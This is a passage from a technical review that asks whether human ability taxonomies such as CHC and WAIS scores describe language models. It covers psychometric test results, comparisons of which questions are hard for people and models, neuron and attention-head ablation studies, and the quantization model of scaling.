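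Epoch AI defends using a single scale for its index by arguing that one dimension predicts scores on individual benchmarks well, and it reports a median correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. It calls an index value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into an expected score on each benchmark, which makes the index easier to interpret. The correlations are a reasonable answer to anyone who doubts that models can be ranked at all, but they don't answer Lewis, because they compare only the order of models on each benchmark, not the distances between them.

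### Which models the claim is about

Neither Krakauer nor Hardy and colleagues grouped their benchmarks by human ability and compared that grouping with others, so their results don't directly test whether models differ along the CHC dimensions. But removing the trend over time, or moving from one period to the next, changed the first component's share of the variance by more than ten percentage points, so anyone who claims that models differ along these dimensions has to say which models they mean.

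The general factor remains after Krakauer subtracts the trend, it appears within both of the periods he could test, and Hardy and colleagues find it in a very different kind of sample. We can't tell from these scores whether it reflects one ability or large budgets spent on many abilities. The smaller factors are too unstable to identify with human abilities.

Researchers could better test whether models also differ along human dimensions by finding a structure in some families of models and then checking whether it holds in unrelated families from the same few months. Adding more models from the same families would not settle the question. If reasoning tests grouped together in each family after allowing for the general factor, that would support the claim that models differ along human dimensions, at least for that generation.

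## What happens when language models take tests made for people

Factor analysis requires scores from many models. A quicker way to describe one model in human terms is to give it an intelligence test and look up its scores in tables that psychologists compiled for people. This produces an ability profile, which estimates the model's level on each of several abilities. But a test measures an ability only if the test-taker uses that ability to solve it. A crossword doesn't measure the vocabulary of someone who copies the solution from the back page.

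### Repeating a string of digits

In the digit span test, an examiner reads out a string of digits and the test-taker repeats it. The strings start short and grow to nine digits. In other rounds, the test-taker gives the digits in reverse or ascending order. People can hold only a few items in mind, so the length at which someone starts to fail indicates their working memory capacity.

In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) gave the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS) to ten language models. On its digit span test, all ten repeated nine digits, which only 17.5% of people aged 25 to 29 can do.

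The models didn't face the limit that stops people. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that compute each new piece of text from their context, meaning all the text they have received and written so far. The examiner's digits stay in the context while the model answers, so it only has to find its place in the original string and copy the next digit. Almost anyone could repeat nine digits if they had them on a sheet of paper. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that turning spoken tests into written prompts gave models an advantage of this kind.

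A system that copies can still make mistakes, but they follow a different pattern. If a model copies each digit correctly with a probability of 0.9999, and its errors are independent, it will repeat nine digits without error 99.9% of the time (0.9999⁹) and 1,600 digits 85% of the time (0.9999¹⁶⁰⁰). Its mistakes come from a constant error rate per digit, not from a limited span.

Gemini Nano, a small Google model and one of the ten tested, got a perfect score for repeating digits forwards, with a span of nine. But it could reverse no more than three digits, and it failed every question that required putting a mixture of letters and numbers in order. Only about 1% of people have a gap of six or more between their forward and backward spans. In a person, an excellent forward span suggests at least a reasonable backward span. Nano's forward span came from copying, which doesn't help with reversing.

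Haznitrama and colleagues met the same problem when they gave models the full history of moves in a memory test. Access to earlier text can also affect how people compare with models. According to *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, people do reasonably well on a set of tricky comprehension questions if they can look back and forth between the text and the question. When the researchers made rereading harder, human accuracy fell below that of a range of language models.

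### Intelligence scores for models

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues turned the WAIS questions into prompts, and two clinical psychologists scored the answers against the norms for people in their late twenties. On this scale, 100 is the human average and 15 points are one standard deviation. The researchers left out the processing speed tests, so they couldn't calculate an overall IQ. Only the six models that accept images took the perceptual reasoning tests, which include completing visual patterns and saying what is missing from a picture.

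All the models except Nano scored between 114 and 145 on verbal comprehension and between 139 and 150 on working memory. On perceptual reasoning, five of the six scored between 50 and 58, below the first percentile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81. The gap between a model's verbal and perceptual scores ranged from 64 to 89 points. About 0.2% of people have a gap that large.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that the positive manifold breaks down once perceptual reasoning is included. This doesn't follow, because test scores can correlate positively across models even when every model is weak at the same test. Their verbal and perceptual scores correlate at about 0.49 across the six models. The working memory and perceptual scores correlate at about −0.08, but most of these scores are at or near the top or bottom of their scales, which leaves little variation to correlate. Six models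 are too few to settle whether the positive manifold holds.

The finding of a perceptual deficit is now partly out of date. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) wrote 428 new questions modelled on the WAIS, many of them harder than the originals, and gave them to six successive Gemini models. In one set of puzzles about balanced scales, the model must work out which shapes balance which others. The researchers wrote one version in words and another in pictures, both based on the same kind of equations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

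| Gemini model | Scales, in words | Scales, in pictures | Completing a visual pattern | Finding what is missing from a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 46 | 31 | 29 | 53 |
| 1.5 Pro | 62 | 28 | 36 | 55 |
| 2.5 Flash | 87 | 69 | 53 | 53 |
| 2.5 Pro | 90 | 69 | 62 | 63 |
| 3.0 Flash | 95 | 92 | 84 | 69 |
| 3.1 Pro | 97 | 97 | 80 | 80 |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues interpret faster progress on the written puzzles as evidence of an architectural bias towards language. But Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 38 of 39 questions correctly on each version, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit of the architecture. A shortage of visual training data, which they also mention, seems a more likely cause. In their limitations, they warn against assuming that models have the same structure as the human brain, and that caution also applies to inferring an architecture from test scores.

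The new digit tests have strings of up to 1,600 items, and the model picks the right string from four options. Gemini 1.5 Flash had scored 139 for working memory on the WAIS, which is the 99.5th percentile. On the longer strings, it got 12 of 18 questions right when it had to match the string and 7 of 18 when it had to reverse it. Gemini 3.0 Flash and 3.1 Pro answered every question correctly, so the extended test no longer separates the best models from one another. It also has no human norms, so its scores can't be converted into IQ points.

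### A paradox that comes from the scoring

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025), a single-author preprint, makes the strongest claim that human tests don't work on models. Reddy tested models on four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing. Each answer was scored in two ways. Exact matching gave 1 if the answer was identical to the expected one and 0 if not, and a language model judged whether the answer contained the right idea.

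Reddy reports in the abstract that models with IQs from 85.0 to 121.4 had exact-match accuracy "approaching zero" on knowledge questions, and that the two scores correlated at only 0.175 across 1,800 answers. Reddy concludes that applying human frameworks to transformers is a category error.

However, the results don't match the abstract. In the tables, every model has 100% exact-match accuracy on the knowledge questions. The near-zero results are for reading and writing, where the average was 9.6%. A sentence after the near-zero claim, the abstract also reports perfect accuracy on knowledge. It counts nine models, but it lists Gemini 3 Pro Preview twice, and the results cover eight.

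The perfect knowledge scores from exact matching are the main puzzle, because the judge rated the same answers as only 37% correct on average. Reddy calls the perfect scores statistically impossible and takes them as a refutation of the human framework. His calculation gives a chance of about 10⁻¹²⁰ that eight models would all get 50 questions right, but it treats every answer as a coin toss. Strong models could easily all get 50 simple questions right. However, two working scoring methods could not disagree this much, so at least one must have failed on these questions. A likely explanation is a fault in the exact-match program, such as comparing the answers with blanks. In that case, the scores would not be evidence about knowledge in either models or people.

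These questions also account for much of the low overall correlation. Reddy publishes averages, standard deviations and correlations for each ability, and combining them for four equally large groups of answers reproduces his figure of 0.175. Repeating the calculation without the knowledge questions gives about 0.47.

Exact matching explains most of the remaining disagreement. A model that answers "The capital of France is Paris" when the expected answer is "Paris" gets 0, although any human examiner would accept it. On quantitative questions, the average was 26% by exact match and 71% by the judge's scoring. This is a good reason not to score models by exact matching, but the problem is with the scoring rule, not the ability categories.

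The IQs are no more reliable. One method of calculation gives Gemini 2.5 Flash the highest IQ, 121.4, but another gives it 80.7. Claude 3 Opus has the lowest IQ by the first method, 85.0, although the judge rated its answers higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's on all four abilities. The scoring instructions printed in the paper assign 1.0 to both correct and incorrect answers, though this may be a typing error, since many of the judge's scores were 0.

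Reddy's argument that human limits on memory don't apply to a transformer is reasonable and doesn't depend on these results. But he overstates it by saying transformers have perfect recall within their context, which Gemini 1.5 Flash's results on long strings contradict. He also didn't test working memory, the ability for which his argument is strongest.

### Whether the same questions are hard

Another way to check whether a test works the same way in people and models is to compare which questions are hard for each. This comparison matters because of how such tests are scored. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) scores children with a formula much like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the formula's simplest form, with α equal to 1, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty.

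Suppose an addition question has a difficulty of −1 for children and a fractions question has a difficulty of 1. A child with an ability of 0 then has a 73% chance of getting the addition question right and a 27% chance on the fractions question. Now suppose the difficulties are reversed for a model. A model with an ability of 0 has a 27% chance on the addition question and a 73% chance on the fractions question. Both have an expected score of one out of two, but the child is better at addition and the model is better at fractions. Equal scores mean the same thing only if each question is equally difficult for both groups, which is part of measurement invariance.

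Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) made the best-known comparison of difficulty for people and models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five kinds of task: adding numbers, unscrambling words, naming cities, answering science questions and transforming information such as schedules. They estimated each question's difficulty from features that matched people's expectations, such as the number of carries in a sum or the popularity of a city, and converted the estimate into the percentage of people expected to fail.

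Models made more errors on questions that people expected to be harder, and this correlation was high except for BLOOM on addition. But they also failed on very easy questions. No LLaMA model answered at least 60% of the easiest questions correctly in any domain, after allowing for guessing in science. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions. A person who can add two 100-digit numbers can certainly add 3,913 and 92, but we can't assume this of a model.

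The study measured what people expected to be difficult more than what they got wrong, and it included no reasoning models. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also published dozens of examples of similar mismatches in newer models, including o1-preview, an early reasoning model. These anecdotes don't show how common the mismatches are.

Studies published since then mostly find that the same kinds of task tend to be hard for people and models. In *HUME* (2025), human and model performance correlated at 0.52 across 19 combinations of task and language. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranks seven kinds of difficult sentence. The ranking for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, correlated with the human ranking at 0.929, which corresponds to two pairs of neighbours swapping places. The main difference was that models had relatively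 more trouble than people with garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong first reading, such as "While the cook ate the soup boiled over". *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) covers only garden-path sentences. It found that six versions of the task had a similar order of difficulty for people and for every model, and that larger models came closer to people on individual questions.

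Agreement is usually much weaker for individual questions within one test. Tan and colleagues compared 22 models that accept images with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany on six tests, ranging from vocabulary to mental rotation. Tests that were hard for children tended to be hard for models, especially larger models. Within a test, however, the correlations between how hard questions were for children and for models were mostly positive but small. Children were relatively better than models at addition and worse at fractions, as in the example above. Children also did better at mentally rotating flat shapes than solid ones, while models did better with solid shapes. However, every model, including GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, was near chance on mental rotation overall.

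*Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' and people's accuracy on 18 analogy problems. Only one combination of model and prompt had a correlation with human accuracy distinguishable from zero (0.526), and it used the smallest model tested, GPT-4o-mini. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimates difficulty from models' answers and finds little or no positive correlation with human ratings on most datasets. These correlations may be weak partly because accuracy on a single question is a less stable measure than an average over many, and because rated difficulty isn't the same as people's actual errors.

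Noise can't explain the more extreme cases. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes puzzles in which the solver finds words that fit spelling rules. On average, more than 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa", but the models missed them more than 92% of the time. The models also agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard (0.457) more than any of them agreed with people, though the two comparisons used different measures. Models can also solve puzzles that people get wrong. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong. The researchers looked for a reason and couldn't find a single one.

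People and models can find the same questions hard without using the same ability. Questions about little-known cities are hard for people, who rarely hear of them, and for models, whose training text rarely mentions them. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that models and people both reason worse about abstract problems and about statements that conflict with their expectations. The researchers think this may be common among systems trained to predict human writing. If so, models' errors resemble ours partly because they learned from us. Shared difficulty is therefore weak evidence for a shared process, while large differences in difficulty are good evidence that a test score doesn't mean the same thing in both groups.

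### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that we should expect the strengths and weaknesses of AI systems to be grouped differently from ours. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others. AI systems differ from us in their architectures, the environment in which they developed, and their goals, which their makers gave them.

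Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a system's intelligence familiar to the extent that it resembles human intelligence, and strange to the extent that it doesn't. It is outwardly familiar if it behaves as we do on intellectual tasks, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. A model that repeats nine digits is outwardly familiar but inwardly strange, because it copies them by a different mechanism than we use. The mechanism claim requires something close to inward familiarity, and also requires that people have the mechanisms.

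Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a high score on an intelligence test doesn't show that a model has the broad abilities we would expect of a person with that score, because at best the tests correlate with broader abilities only in humans. By the same reasoning, a ridiculous mistake doesn't show that a model lacks general ability. Researchers can make a program misclassify an image by altering it in ways that people can't see, and critics have taken this as proof that the program understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which fool people but don't make anyone doubt human intelligence.

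One of their supporting arguments is weaker. Following the psychologist Howard Gardner, they write that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in people, but the positive correlation among scores on different mental tests (the positive manifold) is one of the best-established findings about human test scores. Strange intelligence also doesn't mean that models' strengths are unrelated, since the correlations between benchmarks are even higher across models than across people. The gap on the WAIS shows instead that the profile of abilities within each model differs from the human one. Their main argument only needs human correlations to depend at least partly on human biology and upbringing, which is plausible but hard to prove from tests of people alone.

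### When an odd profile is still informative

A defender of the human taxonomy can reply that an odd profile is still a profile on human dimensions. When a person with a brain injury has an excellent vocabulary and very poor visual reasoning, psychologists report both scores rather than throw away the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise want all ten of their scores shown.

The reply is right that unevenness alone is not an objection. It also answers part of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument, because their complaint about arbitrary weights applies much more to a single total than to a list of separate scores. But the reply assumes that each score still measures one thing in a model. If so, other tests of the same ability should give similar results, and the score should help predict the model's performance on new tasks that need the ability.

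The scales puzzles come close to meeting this condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90% of them right when they were in words and 69% when they were in pictures, and it was also weak at finding what was missing from pictures. We can describe this in human terms as good reasoning held back by poor visual processing. From that description, we would have correctly predicted the model's trouble with visual patterns, where it got 62%.

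Gemini Nano's working memory score combines very uneven results. Nano scored 95 on the WAIS, a little below the human average, based on arithmetic and digit span. Its digit span score was at the 63rd percentile overall, but it was at the 99.6th for repeating digits, the 2nd for reversing them and the 84th for putting them in ascending order. A person at the 63rd percentile would usually score fairly close to that in all three rounds. Reporting copying, sorting and reversing separately would describe Nano better, but those categories would come from the model's behaviour rather than the human taxonomy.

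## Whether parts inside a model correspond to human abilities

Researchers can test whether parts inside a model correspond to human abilities by switching off chosen parts, retesting the model, and then restoring it exactly. If they do correspond, switching off certain parts should severely lower scores on every kind of reasoning test without affecting scores on memory and vocabulary tests.

### Switching off parts of a model

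A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and neurons. Attention heads carry information forward from earlier positions in the text, and neurons process the information at one position. Both add their results to a long list of numbers kept for each position, which later layers use as input. Researchers can switch off a head, a neuron, or a direction (a pattern across the numbers in the list).

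AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, used a method that neuroscientists developed to find the language areas of a person's brain. They gave models 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve made-up words. They ranked all the units at the output of each layer by how reliably each was more active for sentences, and treated the top 1% or fewer as the model's language units. They then ablated these units, meaning they set them to zero. As a control, they ablated an equal number of randomly chosen units.

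Across ten models, ablating the 0.125% of units most associated with language lowered scores on three sets of language tests by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. After losing the top 1% of its language units, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool", but after losing a random 1% it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". The same approach worked less well for other abilities. The reasoning units mattered more than random ones in only three of the ten models, and the units for understanding other people's beliefs did so in only four.

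Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubt that the language units form a language network. A unit's value is seldom exactly zero normally, so forcing it to zero can disrupt the rest of the model, whatever the unit does. Some units also have values up to twenty times larger than those of their neighbours, and even rounding these values off can ruin a model. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the method picked out such units. This seems less likely than they suggest, because AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a statistic that divides each difference by its variability, so large values alone would not put a unit at the top. But repeating "fool" looks more like a general breakdown than a loss of grammar. A random control can't distinguish the two, so researchers also have to give the damaged model tests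 that don't depend on those units.

Ablation can miss parts that matter. In the network described in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), removing a single unit that distinguishes grammatical words from content words barely changed the predictions, because training had spread the same information over many units. To erase the information, researchers have to remove the direction that all these units share.

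### What a double dissociation shows

Damage that ruins one task and spares another doesn't show that the tasks use different parts, since the ruined task may be harder. Suppose both tasks draw on the same resources, and one needs 90% of them while the other needs 50%. Losing 20% of the resources would make the first task fail without affecting the second.

Neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to part A impairs task 1 but not task 2, while damage to part B does the reverse. If both tasks drew on a single pool of resources, damage to it couldn't produce both results.

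A double dissociation doesn't show that two tasks use separate parts of a model. Suppose that, among the 1,000 elements of a mind in Thomson's model, task 1 uses elements 1 to 500 and task 2 uses elements 251 to 750. Destroying elements 1 to 100 impairs only task 1, and destroying elements 651 to 750 impairs only task 2. Yet the tasks share half of their elements, and the mind has no separate modules. A researcher who searches for elements that respond to only one task will leave out the shared ones, so destroying the elements found for each task will produce a double dissociation.

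### Four human domains in six models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, and brain imaging has linked each of these domains to a different network in people. Every question came in two versions with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". They gave each neuron a score for each task:

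score = (z − z′) × s.

Here z is the neuron's activity on the first version, z′ is its activity on the second, and s is how much a slight change in that activity changes the model's preference for the right answer. A neuron scores high only if its activity differs between the versions and influences the answer. Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 per model.

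The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons on both of their lists of top neurons divided by the number on either. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If two lists of equal length have an overlap of J, each shares 2J / (1 + J) of its neurons with the other. Two tasks in the same domain therefore have about 23% of their top neurons in common, and two tasks in different domains about 6%. Random lists would share well under 1%. Even within a domain, more than three quarters of a task's top neurons don't appear on the list of a typical other task.

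Next, they ran each task with another task's top neurons set to the values those neurons would have on the other version of the question, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. For one model, Qwen2.5-32B, they also replaced the neurons' values with their averages. The table shows the fall in its accuracy, in percentage points.

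| Domain of the ablated neurons | Misleading values: same domain | Misleading values: other domains | Average values: same domain | Average values: other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Language and reasoning show a clear double dissociation, since ablating the neurons for other domains also lowered scores on the language tasks by only 0.4 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the effect of ablation on its own tasks and on other tasks was not statistically significant across the six models. Replacing neuron activations with average values also does much less damage than replacing them with misleading ones, because averages remove information without adding false information.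 With average values, scores on physical and social reasoning fell by less than two points, so most of the model's ability in these domains doesn't depend on the neurons that Han and colleagues identified.

The separation also weakens when the lists include more neurons. With the top 0.05% of neurons, overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap between them, but with the top 5% it was only 1.4 times. Ablating the top 5% in Qwen2.5-32B lowered scores by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points outside it. So the most influential neurons are fairly specialised, while the many neurons that contribute a little are mostly shared.

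This may be why Hanna and colleagues, who looked for complete mechanisms, found so much less specialisation. They searched for each task's circuit, the smallest set of connections that can do the task while every other connection carries values from an altered input. They measured how well a circuit does this by

F = (c − b) / (m − b),

where m is the whole model's performance, b its performance on the altered input, and c its performance with only the circuit intact. If m is 0.9, b is 0.1 and c is 0.78, F is 0.85, the minimum they required. They compared tasks of grammar and word meaning with tasks of reasoning, knowledge and keeping track of objects, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

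The median overlap was 0.15 between two language tasks, and 0.11 whether a language task was paired with a non-language task or two non-language tasks were paired. Only closely related tasks overlapped much, such as naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to (0.43). All the circuits included the neurons of every layer. A second measure, F, the share of a task's performance that a circuit recovers, supported the human division better, and the language tasks formed their own group. When Hanna and colleagues ran one language task on another's circuit, the median F was 0.11, compared with 0.01 or 0.05 between language and the other tasks, depending on the direction. But a circuit that recovers 11% of the performance on another language task does not serve language in general.

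### Why a match is easy to find

Researchers who pick the units most active for a human category will always get a list of units, even for an arbitrary category such as questions about cheese, because every ranking has a top 1%. The choice of tasks also affects what they find. Nine of the 20 formal reasoning tasks that Han and colleagues used are arithmetic, and several of these are the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. Such pairs would raise the average overlap within the domain even if arithmetic, logic and code had nothing in common.

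Han and colleagues checked their domains by using a clustering procedure to group the tasks by shared neurons. The groups matched the domains well, scoring 0.78 where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. However, the researchers had set the number of groups to four, so the result doesn't show that there are four domains rather than three or ten.

Tasks in one domain also use similar words, so they might share neurons because of their topic. To test this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the meaning of their questions alone, and the best grouping scored only 0.39. Domain still predicted shared neurons after they controlled for meaning, but the effect was 0.14 with their best measure of sentence meaning and between 0.38 and 0.47 with three cruder measures. Topic therefore probably explains some but not all of the overlap.

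As another check, they ran the analysis on GPT-2, a small early model that failed the reasoning tasks, and found hardly any grouping outside language. They conclude that the grouping depends on the model being able to solve the tasks. But GPT-2 mostly gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning question, so its neuron scores for these tasks may be largely noise, which would also not group by topic.

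Other researchers assign human functions to attention heads. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) reports a double dissociation between heads for finding information in the text and heads for recalling stored knowledge, because masking either set did the most harm to its own function. Calculation and inference held up better when their heads were masked, which suggests that these functions are spread more widely through the model. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) looks for eight functions, including visual reception and decision making, in models that accept images. Masking the heads for a function sometimes reduced accuracy to zero, while masking random heads did little. Random heads are often dispensable, so this comparison shows that the chosen heads matter, but not that "decision making" accurately describes what they do.

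The parts researchers find can depend on the examples they use to find them. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) uses categories from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, and trains a classifier to locate the parts of a model behind each kind of impairment. The effects of removing those parts depended on the data used to train the classifier. If a part served a general ability, removing it should affect results on other data too.

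### Starting from the model's own parts

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by starting with a component and asking what it does. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) examines the heads, about 5% of the total, that fetch relevant information from earlier in a long text. Masking them damaged chain-of-thought reasoning because the model missed important details of the question. These heads don't correspond to a broad human ability, because they do a more basic job that both factual question answering and reasoning require.

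Researchers can still use human categories to describe what they find inside a model. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the attention heads known at the time into four stages modelled on human thought, from recalling knowledge to preparing to express the result. The scheme is convenient for organising a survey, but it is not evidence that models work in those stages.

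Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, began with a property of the model and then tested a theory about people. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes run in the brain without our awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, looked for the directions inside Claude models that represent words the model could say. For each layer they computed

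J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h,

where h is the list of numbers at that layer and h_final the list at the last layer, at the same or a later position in the text. J tells us how a small change at the earlier layer usually affects what the model will say, averaged over a thousand texts. Each word in the vocabulary then has its own direction. Typically about 25 of these directions are active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues call what these few active directions can represent the J-space.

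To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The direction for "spider" was active, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped that direction for the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, these swaps produced the intended new answer in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

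Gurnee and colleagues also gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced its internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The direction for "Spanish" was active in both tasks, but only the first depended on it. They conclude that the J-space serves deliberate reasoning and report, while more automatic processing bypasses it.

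The J-space is better evidence for a human-like part than a list of the most active units, because the researchers defined it by one property, that the model can put its contents into words, and then tested it for others it might have lacked. But it is not evidence of separate abilities, and the researchers say they have not shown that the rest of the model consists of modules with specific functions. Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they mention that the report was still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Experts have therefore examined the finding closely, but their commentary is not an independent replication.

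### Where human categories hold, split or merge

Of the human categories, language corresponds best to parts inside models. Han and colleagues found language neurons, and other neurons handle finer grammatical distinctions. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling 1.1% of a model's neurons changed the part of speech of the next predicted word in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% for random neurons. But *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) finds that some grammatical categories share units, including several kinds of agreement, the matching of word forms as in "the keys are". Disabling the units for a grammatical phenomenon lowered accuracy by 7.61%, compared with 1.68% for random units. Accuracy did not fall most for the phenomena whose units responded most consistently across sentences, so consistent activity is a poor guide to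 how much a unit matters.

The reasoning domains in the study by Han and colleagues don't match the CHC list. Arithmetic, logic and code share neurons, but CHC assigns mathematics to quantitative knowledge and logic to fluid reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues put deduction and theory of mind, the understanding of other people's mental states, in the same component of their AGI definition, but these appear to use largely different neurons. Han and colleagues took their four domains from brain networks, not from correlations between test scores. In people, the network for formal reasoning also supports working memory and attention, so brain networks don't correspond one to one with CHC's broad abilities either.

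The effects of ablating the J-space also don't match the human categories. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position in the text, across a range of Sonnet 4.5's layers, except those for words the model was about to output. The table sorts some of the results by the nearest CHC broad ability, a classification they did not make.

| Nearest broad ability | Little affected | Badly impaired |
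|---|---|---|
| Acquired knowledge | multiple-choice exam questions | trivia questions |
| Reading and writing | finding an answer in a passage, judging grammar | summarising, writing sonnets |
| Fluid reasoning | picking the odd one out | completing analogies, reasoning in two steps |

For all three abilities, the model could still choose or locate an answer but had trouble producing one that depended on something it had to infer. This single dissociation could partly reflect difficulty, since choosing an answer is often easier than producing one. The Spanish passages are stronger evidence of a split because both tasks there used the same fact.

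Working memory may also correspond to more than one mechanism in a model. Ablating the J-space harmed Sonnet 4.5's performance on school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps hold what the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space. A model has to look up those steps to use them, and masking retrieval heads damages this kind of reasoning. Models thus seem to have two ways of keeping an intermediate result available, which depend on different parts. A digit span test, which models pass by copying, probably measures only the ability to look up written text. The evidence comes from different models, so it is not yet a double dissociation.

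## Abilities as many small learned skills and their combinations

Most of the researchers who switched off parts of a model started from a human category and looked for the parts that serve it. Another approach starts from what a model must learn to predict text. A model's abilities might then turn out to be a very large number of small skills, plus some capacity to combine them, and a broad ability such as reasoning would only be a name for many of these skills. Thomson's sampling model is an earlier, similar idea that describes the human mind in terms of tiny elements.

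### How small steps add up to a smooth curve

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss on a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a good prediction has a loss near zero. Average loss falls smoothly as models get larger, but on some individual tasks, models fail up to a certain size and succeed beyond it. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes one explanation for both observations.

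They suppose that knowledge and skills come in small, discrete pieces, which they call quanta. A skill quantum might be a fact or a procedure such as adding numbers, and a network either has learned it or has not. Some skills help with more predictions than others, so a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first, and a larger network gets further down the same list. They also suppose that the frequency with which prediction calls for a skill falls as a power of its rank k on the list:

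pₖ = k^−(α+1) / Z.

Here α is a positive constant, and Z, the sum of k^−(α+1) over all ranks, makes the frequencies add up to 1.

Suppose that each prediction depends on one skill, and that the loss averages a if the model has the skill and b if it doesn't. After the model has learned the first n skills, its average loss is

Lₙ = a(p₁ + … + pₙ) + b(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …).

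The excess loss, Lₙ − a, is therefore proportional to the share of use that falls on skills the model hasn't learned. For large n, the sum in the last bracket is close to the area under the curve k^−(α+1) / Z beyond n, so

Lₙ − a ≈ (b − a) × n^−α / (αZ).

If α is 1, the most useful skill accounts for 61% of all use. Unlearned skills account for about 5.8% of use after ten skills have been learned and 0.6% after a hundred. Each new skill brings a sudden step, but the steps soon become so small that the average looks smooth.

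Real language models improve much more slowly than this. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same text, and found an exponent of 0.083. If every skill takes up about the same number of parameters, α is also 0.083. A model then needs ten times as many skills to cut its excess loss by 17%, and more than 4,000 times as many to halve it.

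They showed that the mechanism can work by building a task made of discrete skills. Each input was a string of 100 binary digits with a marker for one of 500 subtasks, and the network had to say whether the sum of three digits, chosen by the subtask, was odd or even. Some subtasks were much more common than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, roughly in order from the most common subtask to the least, while the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly. The experiment doesn't show whether ordinary text has the same structure.

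### Finding skills from gradients

Michaud and colleagues used gradients to look for skills in a real model. The gradient of a prediction lists how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. If a model uses the same internal mechanisms for two predictions, the same parameters should matter for both, and the two gradients should point in similar directions.

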